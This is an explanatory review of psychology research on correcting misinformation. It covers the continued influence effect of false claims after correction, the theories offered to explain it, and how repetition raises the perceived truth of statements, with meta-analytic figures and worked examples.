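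Simmons, and Butler and colleagues, say a correction works if people who see it are less misled than people who see only the false claim. By this standard, corrections of scientific claims clearly work. Chan and Albarracín estimate the correction effect at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model, but warns against quoting any of these averages because the studies are so different.

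Chan and Albarracín set a higher standard, which they call "debunking", where a correction should eliminate the misconception. They argue, reasonably, that a small reduction in belief may not be enough to change attitudes or behaviour. They estimate the effect that remains after correction at 0.34, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.55, which is good evidence that corrections leave some of the false information's influence in place.

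The researchers also combined the two effects because pooling the results largely removed the signs of bias. Studies of the correction effect seem to be missing results in which corrections failed, while studies of the remaining effect seem to be missing results in which little influence remained. But opposite biases can cancel out on a graph without making the combined number meaningful. If those results really are missing, both the 0.39 and the 0.34 are probably too high.

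The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited it and counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for scientific claims, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. They left out several papers, arguing that these referred to the debunking effect. One of these papers cited the meta-analysis for the statement that debunking is rarely effective, and its readers would probably not realize that the meta-analysis found a positive effect of correction.

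*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* reproduced the main results, but the average effect of debunking became statistically significant with other methods of analysis. The finding that debunking has no detectable effect therefore depends on the method as well as on the definition.

The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, who co-wrote the objection, both signed a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). It concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them.

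The table puts the separate estimates side by side, with all effects as positive d values.

| Meta-analysis | Claims | Correction effect | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* (2017) | False news reports | 1.14–1.33 | 0.75–1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | False claims in general | – | about 0.1 |
| Chan and Albarracín, corrected data | Scientific claims | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Corrections removed slightly more than half of the total in both the 2017 and 2023 rows, although the rows look very different. The share was 56 to 60 percent for news reports (2017) and 53 percent for scientific claims (2023). These shares are rough because many experiments supplied only one of the two effects. They are lower than the four fifths that retraction repaired for two of the claims about John.

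### When does more influence remain?

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective under three conditions:

- the false claim seemed to come from a credible source;
- people had encountered it several times before the correction;
- some time had passed between the claim and the correction.

Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. For the candidate in the bribery story, the worst case would be a report in a trusted newspaper that other outlets repeat for a week before anyone corrects it. A retraction by the newspaper should then help more than a denial from someone else.

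Chan and colleagues add that false claims kept more influence when people were likely to come up with their own explanations for them. They describe a study by Tobias Greitemeyer in which participants read about a scientific hypothesis and the research that supposedly supported it. Even after learning that the journal had retracted the research, participants believed the hypothesis more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of reasons it might be true. Corrections worked better when people were likely to argue against the false claim.

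These patterns mostly come from comparing different studies, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Studies that repeat a claim, for example, may also use longer stories or different topics, so experiments that vary only the repetition are a better test of its effect.

### The limits of short, fictional reports

Researchers often choose stories that mean little to participants, so that earlier opinions don't obscure the effect of the false claim. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* used trust-based working time, an arrangement in which employees organise their own hours, because participants were unlikely to know much or feel strongly about it. The result may not apply to claims that people care about. It could underestimate the lasting influence of a claim that supports someone's political identity, since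 that person has a reason to resist the correction. It could also overestimate the influence of a claim about a famous politician, as the experiments during the 2020 campaign suggest.

Laboratory experiments also make sure that everyone sees the correction, whereas outside the laboratory many people see only the false claim. Even scientists miss retractions. Chan and colleagues cite a study of more than two hundred retracted articles that other papers cited 2,034 times after retraction, usually without mentioning it. This kind of influence is a reason to distribute corrections more widely, but it is little evidence of how well they work on people who read them. Fact-checks can work outside the United States too, when people see them. The consensus statement cites research that found them effective in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

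Corrections can also come much later in real life than in experiments. In the warehouse fire task, the correction comes seven messages after the false claim, and the questions follow immediately. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract the 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In that time, people could repeat the claim, think of reasons for it and act on it.

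A same-day test also cannot show how long a correction's effect will last. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that when people read a correction without first seeing the false claim, the correction no longer reduced their reliance on that claim after a week. It did not backfire by increasing their reliance either.

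## Why does a claim keep its influence when people know it is false?

A false claim probably keeps its influence for more than one reason. Readers may never fully revise their understanding of an event after a correction, or they may take in the correction but not think of it when making a judgement. The most direct experiment so far supports the first explanation, although some of its results fit neither. People also draw conclusions from a false claim, and the correction does not address those conclusions. Finally, it is sometimes reasonable for people to stay slightly more suspicious than they were before they heard the claim.

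### The model-updating account

As people read about an event, they build a situation model, a mental representation of the event that includes its causes and their own inferences. It can also include feelings, such as anger at a company that seems to have been careless. According to the model-updating account, which goes back to Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's 1988 experiments, a false claim keeps its influence because readers do not fully revise this model when they read the correction.

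In the warehouse story, readers want to know why the fire started. The gas cylinders give them a cause, which they use to explain the explosions and to blame the owner for carelessness. When they later read that the closet was empty, they have to remove the cylinders from their mental model of the fire and rethink everything they inferred from them. This takes effort and leaves the fire unexplained. Mickelberg and colleagues explain that people find such a gap uncomfortable and may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one. When someone asks about the explosions, readers who know about the correction still answer from a model that contains the cylinders.

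If this account is right, a claim should have more lasting influence when it explains the main event than when it concerns a side detail. A correction should also work better if it supplies another cause, such as arson. Experiments have supported both predictions, although some influence often remains even when readers have a replacement cause. The account also implies that information about the claim should matter if readers have it while building or revising the model, but should have little effect if it arrives later.

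### The retrieval-failure account

According to the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the claim and the correction in memory, and the problem arises when they make a judgement. A question about the fire, or a candidate's name on a ballot paper, brings the claim to mind automatically. Recalling the correction takes a deliberate search, and if that search fails, people judge as if there had been no correction.

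On this account, a false claim should have more influence if it is very familiar or if people remember the correction poorly. Its influence should grow as memory of the correction fades, and shrink if someone reminds people of the correction just before they answer. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory updating* cites supporting evidence from Swire and colleagues' study of common myths. Corrected beliefs drifted back further towards their old level after a longer delay and among older adults. This drift, called belief regression, seems to be greater when people remember the correction less well.

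Both accounts could be true, since a reader might integrate a correction badly and also fail to recall it. The memory test in the study of 27 fictional candidates does not rule out retrieval failure, because picking out a refutation from four options is easier than recalling it unprompted while rating a candidate.

### Attempts to tell the accounts apart

Many findings fit both accounts. For example, Connor Desai and Reimers point out that a more noticeable correction should be easier both to build into a situation model and to recall. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whether the problem arises while people read the correction or while they answer questions afterwards.

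Brain-scan studies have produced conflicting results. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes one study in which brain regions that help combine information responded differently to retractions than to other messages. This difference appeared while people were reading but not while they were answering questions, which favours the model-updating explanation. A follow-up study found no such difference during reading, and its results pointed to the retrieval explanation instead.

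Sanderson and colleagues tried the simpler method of having people change rooms. Earlier research had shown that people treat a change of place as the start of a new event and find it harder to recall what came before. If a false claim keeps its influence because readers fail to connect it with the correction, having them change rooms between the two should increase that influence.

In the first experiment, 112 students read a news report, such as one about an emergency landing that was first attributed to extreme weather and then, in a correction, to mechanical failure. Half the students moved to a very different room before reading the correction. Moving did not change how much they relied on the false claim. In the second experiment, participants who moved between virtual rooms relied on the false claim less than those who stayed. The researchers suggest that moving may have made the correction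 easier to recall relative to the claim, which fits the retrieval account better.

The experiments therefore do not support the idea that separating a claim from its correction makes the model harder to update. They are a weaker test of the idea that people keep a false claim to avoid a gap, because the retraction in the first experiment supplied a new cause. *Vaccination against misinformation* cites a study of electrical brain activity that suggests a combination of the two accounts, in which people integrate the correction poorly and then recall the false claim strongly.

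### Measuring the situation model

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the model-updating account by measuring what readers' situation models contained. As far as they know, nobody had done this in research on continued influence. They recruited participants online in the UK and analysed data from 435 native English speakers aged 18 to 32.

Everyone read a fictitious eight-paragraph report about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. In the third paragraph, a man said a pharmaceutical company had deliberately dumped toxic waste. In the sixth, another man said that there was no evidence of dumping, that the factory met all standards and that the company was not to blame. The researchers call the first man the informant and the second the retractor.

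Each man was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger, and a 30-word description gave an example of true or misleading information he had shared. Some participants read the description just before the man's statement (early disclosure), while others learned who he was only after reading the statement and answering questions about the event (late disclosure). The two kinds of informant, two kinds of retractor and two timings made eight groups.

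The researchers measured the situation model by asking the same nine questions after the accusation and again after the retraction. The questions covered topics such as the health risk from drinking the water and the possible legal consequences. Two required a percentage and seven a written answer. People could answer without mentioning the company, so their answers showed how far they relied on the accusation to make sense of the event. Raters who did not know which group each answer came from scored the written answers from −2 (strong disagreement with the accusation) to +2 (strong agreement).

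Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including arithmetic and reading parts of *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated their agreement with six statements that repeated the accusation or followed from it, for example that the company should take responsibility.

By then, everyone knew how credible both men were. If people weigh the sources when they recall the two statements, credibility should affect the final ratings in all the groups. If they answer from a situation model they have already built, credibility should affect only the ratings of those who knew about the sources while reading.

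The results mostly matched the second prediction. With early disclosure, participants agreed with the accusation about 0.7 standard deviations more if the informant was a journalist rather than a blogger, and about 0.6 less if the retractor was a journalist. With late disclosure, neither man's credibility had a detectable effect.

The table shows how strongly each factor predicted the next, using standardised coefficients. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations the second factor changes when the first rises by one standard deviation. Going from blogger to journalist is a rise of two standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.35 means a difference of 0.7 standard deviations in the second factor.

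| Link | Early disclosure | Late disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Informant's credibility → final agreement | 0.35 | 0.03* |
| Retractor's credibility → final agreement | −0.32 | −0.05* |
| Model after accusation → model after retraction | 0.39 | 0.11* |
| Model after accusation → final agreement | 0.30 | 0.05* |
| Model after retraction → final agreement | 0.35 | 0.59 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

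The last row most directly supports the model-updating account. In both conditions, participants who still relied on the accusation just after the retraction agreed with it more in the final test.

The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The informant's credibility affected participants' answers through their situation models. A credible informant led participants to rely more on the accusation at first, and this early reliance predicted their answers after the retraction and in the final test. Once the analysis accounted for these steps, the informant's credibility had no detectable effect of its own.

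### What neither account explains

Only about a quarter of the retractor's effect passed through the situation model (−0.08 out of −0.32), whereas the model-updating account predicts that all of it should. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants also remembered the retractor's credibility separately and used it in the final test. They have no explanation for why this did not happen with the informant or with late disclosure. Nine questions may also be only a rough measure of a situation model, in which case the analysis would underestimate how much of the effect passed through it.

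With early disclosure, the situation model from before the retraction still predicted the final ratings, about as strongly as the later one did. This suggests that readers formed a new model after the retraction but kept the old one, and that both influenced their judgement. Hey and colleagues note that this fits a theory by Kendeou and O'Brien in which people never delete information from long-term memory, so old and new information compete. Yet early disclosure did not increase overall agreement with the accusation.

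With late disclosure, participants' initial reliance on the accusation had no detectable link to their reliance on it after the retraction. This fits poorly with the model-updating account, since a claim that someone has built firmly into the model should be harder to remove. The researchers speculate that late disclosure left people more room to interpret the contradiction in their own way. The result matters because most experiments on continued influence do not vary source credibility, so they resemble the late-disclosure condition more than the early one.

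The evidence against the retrieval account is also less decisive than it looks. Information about the sources that arrives late should affect the final ratings only if participants still remember it 45 minutes later. The experiment does not show whether they did, because the researchers showed the descriptions again when asking how credible each man was. Some participants may have forgotten which man was the blogger, which would be a failure of retrieval. Hey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely.

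The researchers also measured the situation models rather than assigning them at random. Someone might rely on the accusation in both the nine answers and the final test simply because they already distrusted drug companies. Because the main experiment had no group that was never exposed to the accusation, it cannot show how much of the accusation's influence remained.

Whichever account is right, it is useful in practice to know that participants gave an unknown source the benefit of the doubt. Before they knew who the informant was, they relied on his accusation as much as participants who knew he was a credible journalist. Learning later that he was an unreliable blogger made no detectable difference.

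### Conclusions that outlast the evidence for them

A voter who reads that a candidate took a bribe may conclude that the candidate is greedy and dishonest. The retraction shows that there was no bribe, but not that the candidate is honest. If the story was the voter's only reason for the conclusion, they should return to their earlier opinion. However, the retraction does not mention the conclusion, so nothing prompts them to reconsider it.

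Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, tested this idea in two preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance. In the first, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The researchers measured how much participants believed the fraud claim and what they inferred about the character and likely behaviour of the person in the article. The second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, also measured how good or bad participants thought the person was, and tested several forms of correction.

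In both experiments, corrections reduced belief in the false claim more than they reduced the beliefs people had inferred from it. In the second, this held across the different forms of correction. The difference helps explain how someone can accept a correction and still dislike the person it clears. It also fits the model-updating account, because a situation model includes the reader's inferences as well as the reported facts.

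However, a smaller reduction does not by itself show that more of the original effect remained. If the fraud story changed participants' view of the person's character less than it changed their belief in the fraud, the correction had less to undo. Testing this would require a group that never saw the story, but the first experiment compared only corrected and uncorrected readers.

In Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), corrections also reduced belief in false claims more than they reduced the negative attitudes those claims had caused. In a study of claims about COVID-19, negative claims stayed persuasive after correction, while positive claims left people with a worse opinion than they had before. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found the same reversal when they corrected false praise of a politician. Unwanted inferences can explain why false blame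 still harms opinions after correction, but not why corrected praise lowers them, since a good impression should also outlast the claim that produced it.

People may also knowingly use a false claim. *To be continued*, a preprint about six experiments with 1,446 participants, found that people often relied on a claim even when they recognised it as misleading. They said it was relevant or helped explain what had happened. Participants who knowingly used the claim relied on it more overall, but their reliance also fell the most after a debriefing.

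These participants remembered the correction, so the retrieval account does not easily explain the result. The preprint proposes that people trade off mental effort against uncertainty, and that a false explanation can keep its influence because it leaves less unexplained. The reason may sometimes be simpler. Someone who has to explain an explosion in a story may mention the only cause the story gave, even if they don't believe it. An experiment would then count that answer as continued influence, even though the person's view of the event was accurate.

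### Can it be rational to remain suspicious?

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that a claim's remaining influence after correction can be rational, whereas the explanations so far mostly treat it as an error. A claim and its correction are two contradictory reports, and the reader often cannot check either. How far the reader should change their mind depends on how reliable each source is.

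Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this precise. Suppose that 10 percent of politicians take bribes. An accusation is five times as likely if the politician is guilty, and a later denial is four times as likely if the politician is innocent. For 1,000 politicians, the numbers could look like this:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politicians | 100 | 900 | 10% |
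| Accused | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Accused, followed by a denial | 10 | 72 | 12% |

Here, half of the guilty politicians are accused, but only a tenth of the innocent ones are. A denial then follows for a fifth of the accused who are guilty and four fifths of the accused who are innocent. Of the 82 politicians in the last row, 10 are guilty, or about 12 percent.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the chance of guilt with the chance of innocence:

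odds after both reports = odds before × 5 ÷ 4

The starting odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are 5 to 36, or about 12 percent. The voter should stay slightly more suspicious than before the accusation, because the accusation was stronger evidence of guilt than the denial was of innocence. If the denial were five times as likely for an innocent politician as for a guilty one, the two would cancel and the probability would return to 10 percent. A stronger denial would take it below 10 percent.

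The answer changes if the correction reveals where the accusation came from. Suppose the newspaper admits that a reporter invented the story without knowing or caring whether the candidate was guilty. The reporter would have been just as likely to accuse an innocent candidate, so the accusation is no longer evidence of guilt and the probability should go back to exactly 10 percent.

How much influence an accusation should rationally keep after a denial depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example, the accusation raises the probability of guilt by 26 percentage points, and only about 2 of them remain after the denial. If the denial were only twice as likely for an innocent politician as for a guilty one, the probability of guilt after it would be 22 percent, and almost half of the increase would remain. Almost any amount of continued influence can look rational with suitable numbers,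 so a fair test of whether people are rational has to use their own estimates.

The order of the reports also matters. A person who issues a correction has usually heard the original claim, so the correction is not independent of it. For example, a newspaper might withdraw a true story because the politician threatens to sue. Such a denial is weaker evidence of innocence than a report by someone who investigated without knowing about the accusation. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019) argue in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* that continued influence is irrational only if the two sources are entirely independent. That is too strong as a general rule, because in the calculation above, suspicion remains even if the sources are independent, since the denial is weaker evidence than the accusation.

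This account explains continued doubt better than it explains a belief echo, because the voter with a 12 percent suspicion has not fully accepted that the candidate is innocent. A voter who is certain there was no bribe can rationally still dislike the candidate only if the accusation is a sign of some other fault, as in the conscious reasoning behind Thorson's cognitive echo.

### Do people reason this way?

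Some experiments broadly fit the rational account. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) reports that a false claim kept more influence when its source was more credible and less when the retractor was more credible. The two effects were about equally strong, and neither depended on the other. Rational readers would respond in these directions, but the result does not show that participants responded by the right amount.

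Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen asked 101 people to estimate how reliable the sources were. On average, these estimates implied that it was rational for a corrected claim to keep some influence. Participants also showed the usual continued influence effect and lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. However, very few of them updated their beliefs as fully as the Bayesian model required, so the average answers may look rational without anyone reasoning this way.

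The 2019 conference paper, which also had 101 participants, used a model that implied belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources should fall. Trust did fall, and participants agreed more than a control group with statements based on the false claim. But when the researchers asked directly how likely the claim was, participants gave lower figures than the model prescribed, so by this measure they gave up the false claim too readily. These comparisons are hard to weigh because the paper describes the control group in one place as not having seen the claim and in another as having seen it without a correction.

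In a later experiment, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a case very like the bribery example (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025, *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*). One prosecutor accused a politician running for re-election of taking a bribe, and another said he had not taken one. The politician was a Democrat, a Republican or of no stated party. Participants rated the probability of the bribe from 0 to 100 before the accusation, after it and after the correction.

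Participants also estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe if the politician was guilty, and if he was innocent. The researchers used these answers to calculate what each participant should believe. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about 8 points, less than the calculation implied for politicians with a stated party. After the correction, average belief was within 3 points of where it started, whatever the politician's party, and did not differ detectably from the calculated level. Individuals' calculated and actual beliefs were moderately correlated, at 0.51.

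Participants rated the accuser about 18 points less reliable than prosecutors in general if he accused a politician from their own party, but only 10 points less if he accused one from the other party. Sanna and colleagues point out that this difference could arise without bias. People thought a politician from their own party was less likely to have taken a bribe, so the accusation surprised them more, and a surprising claim is a reason to doubt its source. Trust in the prosecutor who made the correction did not detectably fall.

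The experiment is good evidence that people can update their beliefs sensibly when a correction comes from a source as credible as the accuser. It cannot rule out a belief echo, because it did not measure how much participants liked the politician. Asking participants to estimate the same probability three times may also have drawn their attention to the latest message. Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that their own repeated ratings had this effect.

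Other results are harder to reconcile with rational updating. In the dead fish experiment, some participants learned that a source was unreliable only after reading his statement. A rational reader would use that information whenever it arrived, but these participants' final ratings showed no sign that they had. If they had forgotten which source was unreliable, the result would reflect the limits of memory rather than faulty reasoning.

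Connor Desai and Reimers came closer to testing an invented accusation. They showed 365 Americans the warehouse fire story as a series of social media posts. Some participants read a plain correction, while others were also told that the false claim was either a lie or an honest mistake. All the corrections reduced use of the claim, but neither explanation worked detectably better than the plain correction, and a second experiment found the same. On the rational account, an explanation should help if it gives readers a reason to disregard the original report. But the plain correction may already have convinced most readers. The first experiment couldn't show how much influence was left, because it had no group that never saw the claim.

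Connor Desai and Reimers also describe an earlier study by Green and Donahue. Some participants learned that the author of a report had made it up, and others learned that there had been a mix-up. Participants thought less of the author who lied, but the false report influenced their beliefs just as much. They evidently understood that he was dishonest but didn't take this into account when judging what he had written.

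John Bullock's experiment conflicts most clearly with the rational account. Once participants knew that the experimenter had invented the candidate's positions, the description told them nothing about him, so their opinion should have returned to its starting point, but it did not. The candidates in Cohen and colleagues' study also stayed less popular, although some of the refutations said the story had been deliberately made up. A made-up story leaves people little rational basis for continued suspicion unless they doubt the refutation.

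## Does repetition make false claims more believable?

Repetition makes false claims more believable, though usually only a little, and each encounter adds less than the one before. It is less certain whether repetition also makes false claims harder to correct. The few direct experiments suggest that repetition can help people remember a correction, but that it leads to more errors when they forget the correction.

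### The basic experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. The statements sounded plausible, but few college students were likely to know whether they were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and participants rated these as truer over time, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the statements that were not repeated stayed the same.

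Most later experiments have the three phases that Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) describe in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. Participants first read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. After a wait of a few minutes to several weeks, they rate the truth of a list of statements, half old and half new. The illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. The new statements serve as the baseline, like the never-exposed group in research on corrections.

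Researchers have found the effect with rumours, product claims and fake news, in young children and in professional fact-checkers. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, add that repetition makes people more willing to share headlines and makes unethical acts seem less unethical. A voter who reads the bribery story five times may therefore find it more believable but the bribe less shocking, so their opinion of the candidate may not fall as much as their belief in the story rises.

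Studies have produced conflicting results on whether repetition affects some people more than others. Zajdler and Schnuerch blame imprecise measurement for much of the conflict. Each person's score is the difference between two averages, often over a small number of statements, so chance affects it heavily. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.4 with a personality trait will look like 0.2, even if the researchers measure the trait perfectly. Recruiting more people would make researchers more confident in the estimate, but it would still be too low.

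### Why repetition works, and what that means for paraphrases

According to the fluency account, people process a repeated statement more easily and treat that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often reasonable because most questions have one true answer and many false ones, so people tend to encounter the true answer more often than any particular false one. Hassan and Barber cite studies in which statements in a clear font or in easily understood speech seemed truer even without repetition, which suggests that ease itself matters.

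The referential account, which Unkelbach and Rom (2017) set out in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, attributes the effect to the way memory connects the parts of a statement. Reading the bribery story once links the candidate, the builder and the bribe in the voter's memory. On the second reading the three are already linked, and the voter takes that coherence as a sign of truth. The two accounts are compatible, since a statement whose parts are already linked should also be easier to process.

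Paraphrases help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the voter reads "The candidate took a bribe from a builder" and later "A property developer paid the politician for a favour." If the ease comes from the look and sound of the words, the second sentence should become only slightly more believable, because almost all of its words are new. It should become much more believable if the ease comes from the meaning. The referential account also predicts an increase, because the new sentence connects the same things in the same way, but it predicts none for "The candidate refused a bribe from a builder", which repeats most of the words but connects them differently.

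The evidence so far suggests that repeating a claim's meaning matters more than repeating its wording. Zhou and Ding (2025) report in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* that people also find a statement truer when they can infer it from what they read earlier. For example, someone who reads that one river is longer than a second, and that the second is longer than a third, may later find it truer that the first is longer than the third. They interpret such results through the referential account, but a fluency account based on meaning could also explain them.

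### How large is the effect?

The best estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The researchers adjusted for small studies with weak results, which seemed to be missing from the literature, and estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Many papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, and the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how the researchers filled these gaps.

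The figure describes the effect of a single earlier exposure, because the researchers excluded experiments in which participants saw a statement several times before judging it. Results also varied widely between studies. The table shows averages for different kinds of experiment and the number of effects each average is based on.

| Feature of the experiment | Average g | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
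| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Same wording both times (verbatim repetition) | 0.36 | 350 |
| Same meaning, new wording (gist repetition) | 0.63 | 16 |
| People only read or listened at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| People did a task unrelated to truth at first | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged truth at first | 0.10 | 78 |
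| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| A sign that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the experiments. Ye and colleagues therefore tested each feature in a separate analysis, holding the others constant. The statements below about which differences are detectable come from that analysis.

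For false news, the headline average of 0.17 is a better guide than 0.37, though it is imprecise, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. The difference between headlines and standard statements was detectable. Researchers usually pick trivia statements that hardly anyone can judge, whereas people often know something about the subjects of headlines. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more careful.

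The high figure for gist repetition may be due to chance, since it rests on only 16 effects and does not differ significantly from the figure for verbatim repetition (p = 0.24). But its interval, 0.35 to 0.91, is well above zero, so rewording a claim probably does not eliminate the effect. This matters for machine-written text because language models can reword a claim any number of times.

The effect of repetition did not detectably differ between true and false statements. It also had no clear relationship to the length of the delay between exposures, although when Henderson and colleagues varied the delay directly in a 2021 experiment, they found the largest effect when the two exposures were minutes apart.

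### Judging truth at first sight

The effect of repetition nearly disappears when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. The average effect was 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero. This may be because thinking about accuracy leads people to recall relevant facts, or because they later remember their first answer and repeat it.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found this with product claims. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about made-up brands, each labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or shown without a source. They then rated the truth of these and 60 new statements. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones, and the increase was about as large for those labelled as advertising as for the others.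 In the second experiment, participants judged the truth of each statement when they first read it, and the effect disappeared. The share of statements that were advertising, either a fifth or three fifths, made no difference in either experiment. Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two reading tasks, which were in separate experiments, but the result agrees with the meta-analysis.

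Ye and colleagues cite studies in which this protection faded after about two days. Someone who stops to ask whether the bribery story is true may resist the effect of its familiarity that evening, but could still be swayed by it when they vote the following week.

### Warnings and signs of falsity

General warnings that some statements may be false had no reliable benefit in the meta-analysis. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 when researchers gave a warning before the first reading and 0.44 when they did not. When the warning came just before the final judgement, the effect was 0.38, compared with 0.37 without one. Many papers did not say whether participants received a warning, so these comparisons are weaker than the total of 366 effects suggests.

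Individual experiments have been more encouraging. Jalbert and colleagues found that warning people before they first read the claims reduced the illusory truth effect, and Udry and Barber's review lists awareness of the effect among the things that reduce it. Ye and colleagues' results differ partly because they excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, so most of their evidence is about the ordinary instructions people get at the start of an experiment.

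Telling people that a particular statement is false or doubtful counters the effect of repetition much better than a general warning does. When participants learned this during the exposure phase, they later rated the statement as slightly less true than new statements. They learned it from a phrase like "it is unlikely that", from a source known to be unreliable, or from being told after reading the statement that it was false.

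Ye and colleagues also compared different signs of falsity. Feedback at the end of the exposure phase lowered the effect most, by 1.12, followed by immediate feedback (0.91), unreliable sources (0.73) and doubtful phrasing (0.57). Labels on the statements made no detectable difference. These numbers make sense only as changes from the effect without any sign, although the paper presents them as effects themselves. Their average is close to the overall change of −0.66 that the paper reports for signs of falsity, and far from the −0.18 in the table.

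These estimates rest on only 7 effects for delayed feedback, 2 for immediate feedback and 5 for labels. The interval for labels runs from a reduction of 0.29 to an increase of 0.38, so it is compatible with both a useful benefit and harm.

Despite the reversal, these signs may not have removed all the influence of the first reading. Participants had little idea whether a new trivia statement was true, so they tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. Someone who remembered that a statement was false should have rated it far below the middle. The average rating for statements identified as false was only 0.18 standard deviations below that for new ones, which suggests that many people had forgotten the information or did not use it.

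### How much does each further exposure add?

In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, 51 people spent about an hour looking at trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rating how interesting each one was. Some statements appeared once and others up to nine times, in random order. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment, with 57 people, showed some statements up to 27 times.

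| Exposures a week earlier | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single exposure raised the rating by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. The next eight exposures added 0.42 and 0.52 points, or about 0.06 per exposure. In the second experiment, another 18 exposures added only 0.09 points, or 0.005 per exposure, and that gain was not statistically detectable. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

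Hassan and Barber used only true statements, because they did not want to leave participants with false beliefs. They also showed the statements in one long session, which is not how people come across rumours. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel dealt with both problems by texting people true and false trivia. Participants received five texts a day for 15 days and replied to each by rating how interesting it was. The next day, 435 of them rated the truth of ten key statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey.

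The rise was again logarithmic. Each doubling of the number of views added about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 6:

rise since the first view ≈ 0.25 × log₂(number of views)

Two views therefore add 0.25 points, four add 0.5 and sixteen add 1.0. It would take another sixteen views to add the next quarter point. (The paper describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, but each step in its analysis was one doubling.)

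Repetition raised the truth ratings of true and false statements equally. Participants rated the true ones about 0.93 points higher on average, so by this estimate a false statement seen sixteen times seemed about as true as a true statement seen once. That comparison depends on the ten statements used, and the gap would be wider for falsehoods that people can easily spot.

Whether the views came on consecutive days or with gaps between them made no detectable difference. An earlier study by Arkes and colleagues with six weekly sessions had found no significant gain after the second. That is consistent with the curve, since the later gains are small enough for a modest experiment to miss. Fazio and colleagues also built a computer model of memory from the usual assumptions about familiarity and truth. It could reproduce the curve only if they added another assumption, for example that memory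 stores the earliest exposures more strongly than later ones.

Someone spreading a false claim therefore gains more by reaching new people than by repeating it to the same people, because a first exposure adds half a point or more, while a tenth adds very little.

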